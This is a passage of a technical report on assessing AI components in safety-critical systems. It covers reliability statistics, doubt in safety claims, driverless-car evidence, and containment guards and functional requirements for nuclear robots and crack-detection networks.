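Littlewood and Strigini worked out what happens when the assessor begins with no useful knowledge. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

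t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. It must already have run for a billion hours without failing to have an even chance of lasting another billion. A favourable prior adds to t₀, in the simplest case by crediting the system with failure-free hours before the test begins. An assessor who has time for only 1,000 hours of testing and wants an even chance of a million more hours without failure must credit the system with 999,000 hours at the start, so nearly all the final confidence comes from the prior.

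Few assessors could justify a complete prior distribution. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a partial statement, such as "I am 80 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 10⁻³". Infinitely many priors fit such a statement, and the method uses the one least favourable to the claim.

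For a run without failures, this choice is easy to follow. Suppose an assessor has confidence θ that the pfd is no more than ε, and wants to show that it is no more than some higher figure p. The least favourable prior puts all the confidence at exactly ε and all the doubt just above p, where an unacceptable component is hardest to distinguish from a good one. After n clean demands, the confidence that the pfd is at most p becomes

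θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The next table shows how many demands the system must handle without failure to give 95 per cent confidence that it fails on at most 1 in 1,000. The prior belief is about a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

| Initial confidence that the pfd is at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean demands needed to claim 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 3,300 |
| 80% | about 1,700 |
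| 90% | about 830 |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who starts out 50 per cent confident in the claim needs about as many demands as the plain formula requires, 3,000, while one who starts at 90 per cent needs almost three-quarters fewer. These figures are not strictly comparable with the plain formula's. Here 95 per cent is the probability that the claim is true, given the assessor's starting belief, whereas in the plain formula it meant that a component worse than the claim would fail the test at least 95 per cent of the time. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that relatively high prior confidence could likewise reduce the test miles for cars to a feasible number.

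But the assessor has to justify the 90 per cent, and a good record with similar projects gives only limited support. Under Littlewood and Strigini's assumptions, a development method that has succeeded n times out of n has an expected chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding again, so eight successes out of eight give 90 per cent. This also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones and that the earlier successes are known to be successes, which here means eight networks with a pfd known to be below 1 in 10,000. For the silo's network, an assessor would have little beyond simulation results and the supplier's reputation. Conservative Bayesian inference helps the assessor avoid overstating what this evidence shows, but the assessor would still need more evidence to justify the 90 per cent.

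### Doubt about the claim itself

Even a well-supported claim may be wrong, because someone overlooked a hazard or made a false assumption. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, set out what this does to the numbers. Let the claimed pfd be q_L, let the probability that the claim is correct be p_L, and let the worst plausible pfd if it is wrong be q_H. The chance of an accident on the next demand is then at most

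p_L × q_L + (1 − p_L) × q_H

In their example, the claimed probability of failure is 10⁻⁹, confidence in the claim is 99 per cent, and the worst case if the claim is wrong is 10⁻³. The resulting probability of failure is about 10⁻⁵, 10,000 times the claimed figure. Almost all of it comes from the 1 per cent of doubt, so a stricter claim would barely change it.

Operation without failures gradually lowers the bound on the probability of failure on demand (pfd). Suppose an assessor is 80 per cent confident in a pfd of 10⁻⁵ and cannot rule out any higher value. After 1,000 demands without a failure, a component that failed one time in ten would almost certainly have failed already, and one that failed once in a million would add little risk. The worst remaining possibility is a pfd of roughly 1 in 1,000, and the bound for the next demand falls to about 10⁻⁴. Further operation keeps lowering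 the bound, but it never quite reaches 10⁻⁵.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025), in *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a recent example of a safety claim that proved wrong in operation. They also show the value of a fall-back argument, which supports a more modest level of safety in case the main claim fails. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, imagines that 90 per cent of newly certified airliner types have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight and that the rest have 10⁻². A passenger on a new type then accepts an accident risk of up to about 1 in 1,000. If a separate fall-back argument gives 90 per cent confidence that even a type that misses the main claim will achieve 10⁻⁴, the bound falls to about 1 in 9,000. According to Strigini, the fall-back argument helps most in early operation and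 less as experience accumulates.

The formula also shows why more testing may not help much with an AI component. Suppose the silo's network passes 30,000 demands, which supports a pfd of 1 in 10,000, but the assessor has a 5 per cent doubt that the test images resemble the real waste. If the images do not resemble it, the pfd might be 1 in 100. The combined bound is about 6 in 10,000. Ten times as many tests with the same kind of images would reduce it only to about 5 in 10,000, because most of the remaining risk comes from the doubt about the images.

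Real operation does have the right mix of inputs, at least while conditions stay the same. This is a good reason to introduce a system gradually and let each period of safe operation justify slightly more use in the next. Rushby's *Indefeasible Assurance* describes aircraft certification this way and credits the idea to Strigini and Povyakalo. A new airliner type enters service with only a few aircraft, so its flight tests need to justify only the first six months or so. Those months then help justify the next six, when more aircraft are flying.

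The method depends on a strong starting belief. Rushby's example assumes more than 90 per cent confidence that the software has no faults, which nobody could claim for an image network. In *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), Koopman objects to using the method for driverless cars. He concludes that testing on the road without a driver is unsafe, and that building confidence step by step does not solve this because other road users bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. The objection is weaker where a failure would harm nobody, as with a robot working behind strong shielding.

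### What driverless cars have shown

Analysts can apply the formula above to driving by treating each mile as a demand. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of American drivers, which was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

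Measuring a rate takes longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate a rate to within 20 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, an analyst needs to count about 96 events. Counting that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. Reported injuries are about seventy times as common, so 125 million miles would be enough to measure their rate.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had reported 127 million driverless miles by September 2025. At the average rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about 98 reported injuries over that distance. If a fleet had a fifth as many, chance could not plausibly explain the difference. Waymo's researchers have reported a similar reduction, with roughly 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas. In an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, they found about 85 per cent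 fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury, but that estimate rested on a handful of crashes, so the true reduction could be noticeably larger or smaller.

Deaths are still too rare for 127 million miles to show much about the death rate. Average human drivers would have caused about 1.4 deaths over that distance, with about a one-in-four chance of causing none. Even a record of no deaths would support only an upper limit of about 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, more than twice the human average Kalra and Paddock used.

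Estimating the reliability of a fleet that has already had a fatal crash requires a calculation that allows for failures. Conservative Bayesian methods originally dealt with nuclear protection systems, where any failure is serious and a test record is acceptable only if it has no failures. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* extended these methods to records that include failures. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) continued the work and compared its results with the RAND figures.

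Waymo's injury figures are the best evidence so far that it is possible to measure the accident rate of a system built around neural networks. But they describe the whole system, including its sensors, maps and the staff who assist the cars remotely. They also cover many software versions, in cities Waymo chose. The figures are therefore stronger evidence about how Waymo runs its service than about any one neural network. Waymo's safety case also relies on other evidence.

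### The dispute over numerical claims

ONR and the Environment Agency report that the 2023 sandbox held a workshop on this question for the glovebox robot. The participants did not think anyone could yet make a numerical claim about an AI component, and they noted that earlier attempts to assign a safety integrity level to AI had failed. They also feared that such numbers "could drive the wrong behaviours". One plausible worry is that a designer will use a figure of 1 in 1,000 to justify removing a physical barrier. Littlewood and Strigini met a similar view in 2011 among some software engineers they respected, who thought that demanding probabilities for design faults was "a dangerous temptation for self-delusion".

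Littlewood and Strigini argued that people who refuse to state a probability still have to decide whether a system is safe enough, and that they make the decision with their uncertainty hidden. They also saw it as a benefit of the calculation if it showed that the grounds for confidence were weak.

Other researchers have tried to produce the missing number. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), by Dong, Zhao, Huang and colleagues, proposes a reliability model for classifiers, components that sort inputs into categories. An earlier version appears in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021). Both versions combine the operational profile (how often each kind of input occurs in use) with evidence of robustness (how well the classifier handles small changes to an input).

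The analyst divides the possible inputs into small cells, estimates how often real inputs will fall into each cell, and tests variations within the cell to estimate how often the classifier gets them wrong. The overall failure probability is

the sum, over all cells, of (share of inputs in the cell) × (failure probability in the cell)

This is the same calculation as for the wet and dry waste, with many more cells. It can be much more efficient than waiting for random demands. In that example, only one grab in a hundred was wet, but wet waste caused more than four-fifths of the failures. A tester who knows this can collect several hundred wet images and measure the failure rate on wet waste directly.

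This efficiency requires stronger assumptions. An error in the shares directly affects the estimate. If 3 per cent of the waste is wet rather than the assumed 1 per cent, the estimate should be nearly three times as high. A kind of input that never appeared in the operational data receives a share close to zero, so the most worrying cases barely affect the estimate. The analyst must also assume that every input in a cell has the same correct answer. This is reasonable for slightly blurred copies of one photograph, but less so near the boundary between waste that is safe to dig and waste that is not.

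With camera images, there are so many cells that the analyst can examine only a tiny sample. Varying known photographs also gives little evidence of how the component handles an object that appears in none of them, such as a broken tool lying in the waste. The method is most convincing when a component has a few measured inputs and a stable, well-recorded pattern of use.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Dong and colleagues show how to calculate a number once someone has established the conditions. The sandbox participants doubted that anyone could establish them for a component doing safety-related work, and they had good reason to doubt it for cameras in a changing environment. However, they also suggested that a robot's record of many hours of industrial operation might support claims of lower reliability, which are also numerical.

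### Which numbers are attainable

A pfd between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 is feasible for many components. In the sandbox's other application, AI would help to find defects in a nuclear plant's structures, where human inspectors detect around 90 per cent of them. To show at 95 per cent confidence that the AI component misses no more than 1 in 10, a tester must test it on 29 defects with no misses, or 46 with one. The main difficulty is finding 29 independent defects like those the plant will develop.

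A claimed probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 1,000 is realistic only where the work is repetitive and the surroundings are controlled. A glovebox robot that made 50 transfers a day would complete 3,000 in two months. The assessor would also need to be confident that conditions in the glovebox will stay the same. If a change could raise the pfd to 1 in 10, a 1 per cent chance of that change would by itself contribute 1 in 1,000 to the overall pfd.

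At 1 in 10,000, the same robot would need about 600 working days with the same network, materials and lighting, and the tolerable chance of such a change would fall to 0.1 per cent. A few heavily used components in very stable settings might achieve this. For failure rates below 1 in 10,000, and certainly for any near 10⁻⁹ per hour, no realistic amount of testing can support a claim for an AI component on its own. An operator who needs a rate that low has to get most of the reliability from other equipment.

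## When is it better to manage the consequences of failure?

How often an AI component fails is only part of what determines how often it harms somebody. Three factors multiply together:

frequency of harm = occasions per year × chance that the component fails × chance that the failure causes harm

Testing can rarely show that the second factor is very small. The third factor depends on things like how hard a robot arm can push, how thick the wall beside it is, and whether a relay cuts the power in time. Engineers can calculate or measure these, and the equipment is often simple enough for them to know how it fails.

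A safety case needs an upper limit on harm rather than an exact figure. Nobody knows the chance that the component fails, but no chance is greater than 1, so an operator can put 1 in its place:

frequency of harm ≤ occasions per year × chance that a failure causes harm

If the right-hand side is small enough, the system is safe enough however bad the component is. The calculation has to cover the worst failure, since a wall that survives an average knock may not survive the hardest one. It also has to allow for common-cause failures, such as a broken sensor that both makes the silo's network dig too deep and stops the depth limiter from acting.

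### Assuming that the component fails

ONR and the Environment Agency give advice based on the same reasoning in their report on the 2023 sandbox. If a failure of the AI component could have significant consequences, the user should assume that it has failed and set its probability of failure to 1. The user should also assume that any significant unintended consequence has occurred. The regulators regard this caution as reasonable until there is a way to assess the uncertainty in AI.

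Nuclear engineers make this kind of assumption when they design a reactor's emergency cooling. They suppose that a large pipe has broken and work out whether the rest of the plant can cope. They don't expect the pipe to break, and the operator still buys good pipes. Similarly, setting the AI's failure probability to 1 means that the safety case takes no credit for the AI working, however well it performs.

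The operator still has to know what a failure could do. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn that AI may fail in unexpected ways and that the effects may also spread unexpectedly. They add that other components can limit the AI's possible outputs, which may remove the consequences of even an unexpected failure. This is the main attraction of the approach, because nobody can list every way a neural network might misread an image. An engineer can instead find the largest force that a set of motors can produce, and that limit applies however the network misreads the image.

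### Safe AI and the safe use of AI

In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, Winther and Fredriksen (2025) of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology distinguish between making an AI component safe and using it safely. They worry that too much work aims at making the component safe. An operator who needs assurance for the component itself has to constrain it, for instance by choosing a simpler model, imposing rules during training, or discarding any output that a checking program cannot approve. Each of these constraints may lose the performance that made AI attractive.

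One of their examples is a car whose adaptive cruise control uses cameras and a neural network to keep a comfortable distance from the vehicle in front. If a separate system with radar and simple rules prevents collisions, the network needs much less assurance, because its mistakes lead to a jerky ride and some needless braking. The example is optimistic about how well simple rules work on the road, where radar can have trouble telling a stopped lorry from a sign.

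Winther and Fredriksen's argument is more convincing for industrial plants. Suppose a chemical works already has an ordinary control program and an independent trip system that can shut the process down. They would leave both in place and add an AI controller and a selector. In each control cycle, the selector checks the state of the process and gives control to either the AI or the old program. The operator then has to show that the new parts cannot interfere with the trip system, whose own justification stays the same. They conclude that AI in such a plant is often a problem of reliability instead of safety, because a bad decision leads to a shutdown.

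The two problems are harder to separate than this suggests. Like the silo's depth limiter, the trip system lets more accidents through if the AI places more demands on it. The selector and the old control program reduce those demands, so safety depends on them too, even if the operator installed them to avoid shutdowns.

### Three claims an operator can make

Adelard describes three claims that could justify using a component that will sometimes fail:

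- The system can tolerate the failure, because even a wrong output causes no hazard.
- The failure could cause a hazard, but other parts of the system prevent it.
- The failure could cause a hazard, but the AI prevents or reduces a more serious risk.

One system may need all three, since different hazards call for different claims.

To claim that the system tolerates failure, an operator may try to show that the AI component has no influence on safety. This can be difficult because a component can affect safety through the people who use it. For example, an AI tool that searches a plant's records for patterns may have no connection to the trip system, but somebody reads its results and acts on them. The claim therefore has to cover what that person might do after a misleading result.

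If the component does influence safety, the operator can use guards to limit what its output can do. The output format may restrict it, for example to whole numbers in a fixed range. Conventional software may also cap the value, or a mechanical stop may keep a valve from opening too far. The operator then has to show that every output within the limits is safe. The system doesn't need to check whether a particular output is correct, and the plant runs normally either way.

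Limiting each output separately may not be enough to keep a system safe. Suppose an AI component controls two valves that fill a tank, and a stop prevents each from opening more than 60 per cent. Opening one valve that far may be safe, but opening both may overflow the tank. Adelard requires the operator to show that all combinations within the limits are safe. Five controls with 100 positions each have 10 billion combinations, too many to test individually, so the operator needs an argument from physics, such as the largest total flow the pipes can carry. Adelard also notes that AI control can be oversensitive to noise and start to oscillate. A valve that opens and closes all day can wear out even if it stays within its limits.

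An operator who claims that other parts prevent the hazard has to show that something or somebody will notice the problem, act in time and bring the system to a safe state. This requires more of the surrounding equipment than tolerance does, because a monitor has to recognise that something is going wrong, whereas a mechanical stop works without detecting anything.

To claim that the AI removes more risk than it adds, a safety case needs evidence about both risks. AI may reduce risk by doing a job that nobody could do before, doing an existing job better, or keeping a person away from danger. Adelard doubts that a marginal improvement on some inputs would be enough, particularly if the component can also fail in new ways. An apparent benefit can also depend on failures being independent. For example, replacing one large vehicle with several small autonomous ones reduces the harm from a single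 crash, but if they all run the same network, the same conditions may cause them all to fail.

Here the operator cannot set the failure probability to 1 throughout, because a component that always fails brings no benefit. The operator therefore needs some evidence of ordinary performance, but the claimed failure probability need not be very low. Testing can feasibly support a claim of 1 in 100 or 1 in 500, but not 1 in a million.

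### Sorting uses by autonomy, significance and detectability

How much of this work an operator has to do depends on how the AI is used. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC sort uses of AI into four regions, based on how significant a failure would be and how autonomous the AI is.

| | AI informs or assists people | AI acts under supervision or alone |
|---|---|---|
| Failure could significantly affect safety or security | Region 3 | Region 4 |
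| Failure has minimal or no effect on safety or security | Region 1 | Region 2 |

Region 3 includes AI tools that help to design safety systems. Their output needs a thorough check, because an error that gets through could be present at several reactors if they all used the same tool. Such a tool can be useful even if most of its proposals are bad because, as Adelard points out, it needs to produce only one good design that conventional analysis can identify.

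Region 4 includes AI algorithms that control or protect a reactor. Because it is so hard to show that the AI works, most of the practical work in this region is adding equipment that contains its failures. Adding these guards in effect moves a use from region 4 to region 2, because the AI is as autonomous as before but its failures matter less.

In its route map for ONR, Adelard also considers whether anyone would notice a failure. It counts a failure as detectable if a conventional monitor would easily catch it or it would be obvious to a person. An undetectable failure typically produces output that is plausible but wrong, and it may go unnoticed until it causes problems in other equipment. The table gives Adelard's ratings for the risk of deployment.

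| | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact | Significant impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detectable | Low | Low | Medium |
| Failures undetectable | Low | Medium | High |

The ratings don't account for how often the component fails, so they fit well with assuming a failure probability of 1. Designers can also lower a rating without improving the AI. Making failures easier to detect lowers it by one step in two of the columns, and reducing their impact can lower it too.

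The rating most open to question is "low" for an undetectable failure with no impact on safety functions. The three regulators' example of an AI system that recommends less turbine maintenance at first seems to fit this category, because the turbine is not a safety system and nobody can tell from a single recommendation that it is bad. The resulting needless trips and reactor shutdowns may not happen until months later.

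Suppose the reactor's protection system faces one demand a year and has a pfd of 1 in 10,000, so it fails about once in 10,000 years. If poor maintenance adds three demands a year, the system fails about once in 2,500 years. The AI has then made an accident four times as likely without changing any safety equipment. Adelard warns that a non-safety AI system with frequent failures or false alarms may stress other plant systems and operators. Anyone who claims that a component doesn't affect safety therefore has to trace its indirect effects first.

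The operator can also limit this harm. The plant's engineers could list maintenance tasks that the AI may not remove, set a maximum interval for each of the others, and restore the old schedule if the number of trips rises. Even if the AI were certain to fail, the turbine would then receive at least the minimum maintenance, and engineers can estimate how often it would trip in that case.

### The robotic glovebox

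The robot in the 2023 sandbox was a more direct hazard. Technicians now reach into a glovebox through gloves fixed in its wall, which is slow and exposes them to radiation. ONR and the Environment Agency asked participants to consider two ways of using robot arms instead. A person could drive the arms remotely while the AI pushed back through the controls to prevent a collision, or the AI could carry out whole tasks while a person supervised from a distance. The main hazards were a leak, which would create a large amount of radioactive waste, and harm to the operator. The arms might also be holding tools when something went wrong.

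Participants suggested breaking the robot's tasks into small steps and using a conventional system to confirm the movements one vector at a time, where a vector is a single move with a direction and a length. If the network outputs a move of five centimetres to the left, a conventional program could work out where the arm would end up and check that its path stays inside a permitted zone and below a permitted speed before letting the motors run. The program does not need to check whether the move is sensible. Engineers can specify it, read its code and test it at its boundaries, as they would the silo's depth limiter.

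Suppose, for illustration, that the robot makes 10,000 movements a year. With the AI's failure probability at 1, each movement is a demand on this limiter. If the limiter has a pfd of 10⁻⁵, the best figure in the SIL 4 band, the result is

10,000 × 0.00001 = 0.1 dangerous contacts a year

or one every ten years. The sheer number of demands uses up nearly all the limiter's reliability. IEC 61508 has a separate scale for equipment in frequent or continuous use, and on that scale 0.1 failures a year, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, falls just short of even SIL 1. To bring dangerous contacts down to one in 10,000 years, the limiter would need a pfd of 10⁻⁸.

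A real limiter may also break and stay broken. The robot makes more than one movement an hour, so if we assume the AI component is certain to fail, a dangerous contact would happen long before a monthly test found the broken limiter.

A containment that could withstand every force engineers could postulate for the arm in a fault would avoid this calculation, because it would not have to detect anything or switch anything off. The sandbox participants identified replacing the glovebox with such a containment as the key engineering change for autonomous operation.

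To find the hardest blow the arm can deliver, engineers start with the motors. As a simplified example, a joint whose motor produces at most 50 newton metres of torque can push with 100 newtons at a reach of half a metre and 200 newtons at a quarter of a metre, so they have to look for the posture that gives the most force. They then account for the arm's speed. Ten kilograms moving at one metre a second carries five joules of energy, and at half that speed it carries a quarter as much. Last, they consider what the arm might be holding, since a screwdriver concentrates the force on a small area. The wall, windows and seals must all withstand the hardest blow with a margin.

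Two other options considered in the sandbox were making the arm weaker and designing the layout so that the arm could not hit the containment at all. Smaller motors may be cheaper than thicker walls. They need to be physically smaller because a software limit on a strong motor's force is another active device with its own probability of failure on demand.

Containment still leaves some hazards. Repeated blows can fatigue the wall, so it needs inspection, and the arm can drop or spill material inside. According to one note from the sandbox, a robot strong enough to change the form of the material might cause criticality, an accidental nuclear chain reaction. A wall would not prevent this, but the operator could limit how much fissile material enters the containment so that no arrangement of it could start a chain reaction. The sealed design also makes repairs harder, and the participants noted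 that the operator would need a way to replace safety-related parts such as cameras.

If the AI fails, the system should automatically enter a safe state and give the operator enough time to decide what to do. For a robot arm that isn't holding anything, the safe state may be to stop with the power off. An arm holding an open container of powder would also need brakes that engage when the power is cut, because without them the arm would drop and spill the powder.

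The participants also recommended locking the AI algorithm, so that it does not learn in service, and controlling any modification to it. They thought systems that keep learning might serve as aids with no safety role but were unlikely to be justifiable in safety-related operation. Such systems might also conflict with nuclear site licence conditions on modifications and operating instructions. Winther and Fredriksen disagree and argue that an AI controller can keep learning if the safety case treats it as a black box. Their argument holds for the wall, which is equally strong whatever the network has learned. Locking the algorithm protects the rest of the evidence, such as how often the robot drops things or triggers a limiter.

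The benefit is a lower radiation dose. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest that the risk of the AI damaging the containment may be negligible compared with this benefit, but they advise designers to think about recovery from failures too. The dose from recovery work can determine whether the robot lowers the total dose. If ten technicians each receive two millisieverts a year from the present work, a tenth of the British legal limit for a worker, the robot would save a total of 20 millisieverts a year. If people have to go in and free the arm after each breakdown, and receive a total of one millisievert each time, twenty breakdowns a year would cancel the saving.

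Twenty breakdowns in 10,000 movements is 1 in 500, and about 1,500 movements without a breakdown would show with 95 per cent confidence that the robot is at least that reliable. To save nine-tenths of the dose, the robot could break down only twice a year, or once in 5,000 movements, and the test would take 15,000 movements. This is feasible because the operator can run the test with harmless material in a copy of the containment, and the safety of the wall does not depend on the result.

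### A pond robot and a real glovebox

Anderson and Dennis (2023), in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, made a similar argument for an imaginary robot that uses AI to survey a pond of spent nuclear fuel more than ten metres deep. They identified several hazards, including splashes from the propellers, a breakdown that makes the robot impossible to recover and a hydrogen explosion at the surface. They developed the safety case for one hazard, a collision with the pond or its contents. They assumed, based on experience of such ponds, that the dose from a collision would be less than two millisieverts.

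Anderson and Dennis's guard consists of whiskers around the robot. When a whisker touches something, it operates a small switch, which opens a relay and cuts the power to the propellers. They are reasonably certain that an operator could use this method now. Because the guard is simple, engineers can make a firm claim about its reliability without making any claim about the image network. It is also crude, since a robot without power cannot steer around the obstacle or back away. The whiskers would also have to be at least as long as the robot's stopping distance. If the robot moves at 20 centimetres a second and takes 20 centimetres to stop, it needs whiskers at least 20 centimetres long to prevent a bump.

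Anderson and Dennis found that even this design needs a minimal claim about how often the guard has to act. If the robot keeps running into things, the switches wear out, and staff may start to ignore or disable the guard. A poor AI component can therefore make its own safeguard less reliable, which a fixed probability of failure on demand (pfd) doesn't account for.

Anderson and Dennis also sketched a more capable alternative, in which a rule-based program would take readings from the image network and from a separate conventional collision sensor, and steer the robot away if either detected an obstacle. Engineers could verify the rules mathematically, but they judged that the software tools for this were not yet mature enough, which left the operator with only the simpler guard ready to use.

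Neither of these robots was actually deployed. In late 2024, Hume described work on a "first of a kind" safety case for an autonomous glovebox at RAICo, a British collaboration on robotics and AI for nuclear decommissioning. The team was using University of York guidance on assuring autonomous systems in complex environments. Hume argued for the robot on the grounds that people in protective equipment work slowly under heavy supervision, and that decommissioning by hand will always put them at risk. The safety case was still in development, so it offered a method but no evidence that a regulator would accept the result.

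### What the assumption of failure costs

Setting an AI component's failure probability to 1 is a good way to decide how strong a barrier should be, but it can exaggerate the risk of using a robot instead of a person. An assessor who compares that probability with a technician's error rate of 1 in 1,000 will almost always favour the technician, even if the robot is better and the work exposes people to radiation. Choosing between them requires realistic estimates for both, with the uncertainty stated.

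It is also unrealistic to assume that the robot would head for the wall on all 10,000 movements a year, because the operator would soon take it out of service. The operator can make this a design rule by having the robot lock itself out whenever the limiter acts, until somebody has investigated. If each investigation takes a working day, the limiter faces at most about 250 demands a year instead of 10,000. With the same pfd of 10⁻⁵, dangerous contacts fall from one in ten years to one in 400, without any claim about the AI. The lockout has to be as dependable as the limiter, and staff must not get into the habit of resetting it without investigating.

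Guards can also restrict an AI so much that there is no reason to use it. Adelard notes that tighter limits make a system easier to check but give up some of its benefits. At the extreme, a robot that may move only along one approved path could follow an ordinary program. As a partial remedy, Winther and Fredriksen suggest monitoring the state of the plant instead of the AI's outputs. Many industrial processes change slowly, so a guard can let the AI do something unusual and step in only if the process approaches a real limit. This gives the AI the most freedom but leaves the guard the least time to act.

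Another objection is that limiting an AI component's outputs to a safe range doesn't show that the component is useful. Adelard observes that a random number generator would pass a test of bounded outputs. If every valve position between 20 and 60 per cent is safe, a device that picks positions at random within that range is safe but useless. An operator who has to make risk as low as reasonably practicable must also show why AI is preferable to a conventional controller, which would be easier to justify. For the valve, the operator might run a trial to show that the AI holds the temperature steadier than the existing controller. This evidence can be much weaker than a safety claim would need, because the guards protect against rare disasters and the trial only has to show that the AI is useful in normal operation.

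### When it is the better choice

Managing the consequences works best when engineers can work out the worst outcome from the machine's physical limits, which is easiest for a slow, weak machine in a closed space. Adelard expects fully autonomous AI to be limited for now to uses with no safety significance or with external constraints on its behaviour, such as a robot in an enclosed area. The approach also suits uses where stopping is safe and causes little disruption. It is less suitable where every needless stop is a hazard, or where conventional equipment cannot intervene in time.

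The guard has to be much easier to justify than the AI component. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC recommend using the simplest possible technology for the guard, because engineers can understand nearly all the ways it can fail. If the guard needs its own neural network to recognise danger, the operator has to justify a second AI component. The guard also needs its own sensors and power supply, or at least ones whose failure leads to a safe state.

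The choice of guard depends on the number of demands. A passive barrier is preferable where the AI acts thousands of times a year. A limiter or trip system can be enough where dangerous demands are rare, but the operator needs a reason to believe they will stay rare. That reason may be a lockout, a trial of the AI, or a count of demands in service with an agreed limit at which the AI is withdrawn.

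In some cases it is better to gather evidence about the component itself. A small decision tree that an engineer can read may take less work to verify than strong containment takes to build. The same can be true when a component repeats a task often in constant conditions, and a few months of trials would support the modest claim that the operator needs. Most operators will combine this evidence with containment, and they can change the balance as they gain experience.

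If none of this limits harm to an acceptable level, the operator can still change the job. Moving more slowly, handling less radioactive material or having the AI component advise instead of control would each make the worst outcome less severe, even without a guard.

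## What can functional requirements show in the meantime?

A strong wall limits the harm a glovebox robot can do, but the operator still has to show that the robot does its job. Other AI components have no wall to contain their failures. If a neural network inspects a nuclear plant's pipes for cracks, a crack it misses may grow until the pipe leaks.

ONR and the Environment Agency propose judging success by whether the whole system's outputs meet its functional requirements, instead of by a reliability figure for the component. A functional requirement states what a system must do, under which conditions and how well. For example, the glovebox robot might have to move 100 grams of powder between two containers and spill no more than one gram. An assessor can check this with scales and does not need to understand the network.

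### Writing a requirement that someone can test

"Find every crack" is a poor requirement for a neural network, because any network will probably miss one eventually. Adelard advises developers to avoid absolute requirements and state the range of inputs and the acceptable performance, which can differ between types of error. A testable requirement therefore needs an operating domain, a definition of each type of error, a tolerated rate for each, and a rule for what the component should do outside its domain.

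The operating domain can also place duties on the operator. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) gives the example of an infrared camera that detects workers by their body heat. The camera works only if their clothing lets enough heat through, so the operator may have to restrict what workers wear.

The tolerated rates should come from what the whole system can withstand. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through an example from aviation. The system uses a camera on a taxiing aircraft to detect no-entry signs and warns the pilots if they are approaching one. The pilots are already watching for signs, so the warning is an extra layer of protection, and the safety analysis allows the system to miss a sign 1 time in 5,000.

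The network examines 12 images during the approach, and the system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. The system therefore misses the sign only if the network fails on seven or more images. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of this is

the sum, for k from 7 to 12, of C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. With p at 1 in 10, the result is about 1 in 20,000, comfortably inside the limit. Pai therefore requires the network to miss the sign in no more than 1 image in 10, which is a modest demand. Adler and Klaes put the error rates of typical classifiers between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000.

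The weak point is the assumption that the images are independent. Successive images of a sign are nearly identical, so the network might miss a dirty sign in all 12. In the worst case, a network that misses 1 image in 10 would also miss 1 sign in 10, which is 500 times the limit. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, and allows the assumption for setting the requirement but not for verifying it. To verify the limit of 1 in 5,000 directly, a tester would need about 15,000 separate approaches without a missed sign. Developers can use the per-image figure as a target, but safety depends on how often the network misses a sign.

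### Searching a structure for defects

In the sandbox's search for structural defects, the AI has to match the inspectors' detection rate of about 90 per cent. It could act as an adviser, recommending places to inspect, or as a supervisor, in which case nobody inspects the places it clears.

Suppose the component looks for cracks in photographs of welds. Its operating domain might be stainless-steel pipe welds, cleaned to a set standard and photographed by a particular camera and lamp from 20 to 30 centimetres away. The table lists invented requirements and the number of independent test cases that would support each at 95 per cent confidence.

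| Error | Tolerated rate | Cases needed with no error | Cases needed with one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a crack longer than 10 mm | 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| Misses a crack of 3 to 10 mm | 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| Misses a crack of 1 to 3 mm | 1 in 5 | 14 | 22 |
| Reports a crack in a sound weld | 1 in 20 | 59 | 93 |

Each crack size needs its own limit because an overall score can hide the worst errors. If one crack in ten is long, a component that missed every long crack and found all the others would still detect 90 per cent, the same as the inspectors. The limit on false alarms matters because most welds are sound. If ten welds in 1,000 are cracked, a component with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 20 would raise about 50 false alarms while finding nine or ten real cracks.

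The component should give no verdict and refer the weld to an inspector when an image is outside its domain, for example because it is blurred or shows an unfamiliar kind of weld. Testers can check this with such images. The operator also needs a limit on referrals, or the component could meet every other requirement by referring every weld. Some networks produce a confidence score with each answer, but Adelard warns against relying on it in operation, because there is little evidence that the score matches the chance that the answer is right.

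A successful test would show that the component meets these limits on cracks like those in the test set. Ten photographs of one crack count as one case, so the tester needs 299 different long cracks, more than most plants will ever have. The tester also has to know where the cracks are. A test set of cracks that inspectors found in service leaves out the 10 per cent they missed, so the test can't show whether the component would miss those too. Test pieces with deliberately made cracks avoid this problem, but the operator then has to show that artificial cracks look like natural ones.

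### SMIRK, a published safety case

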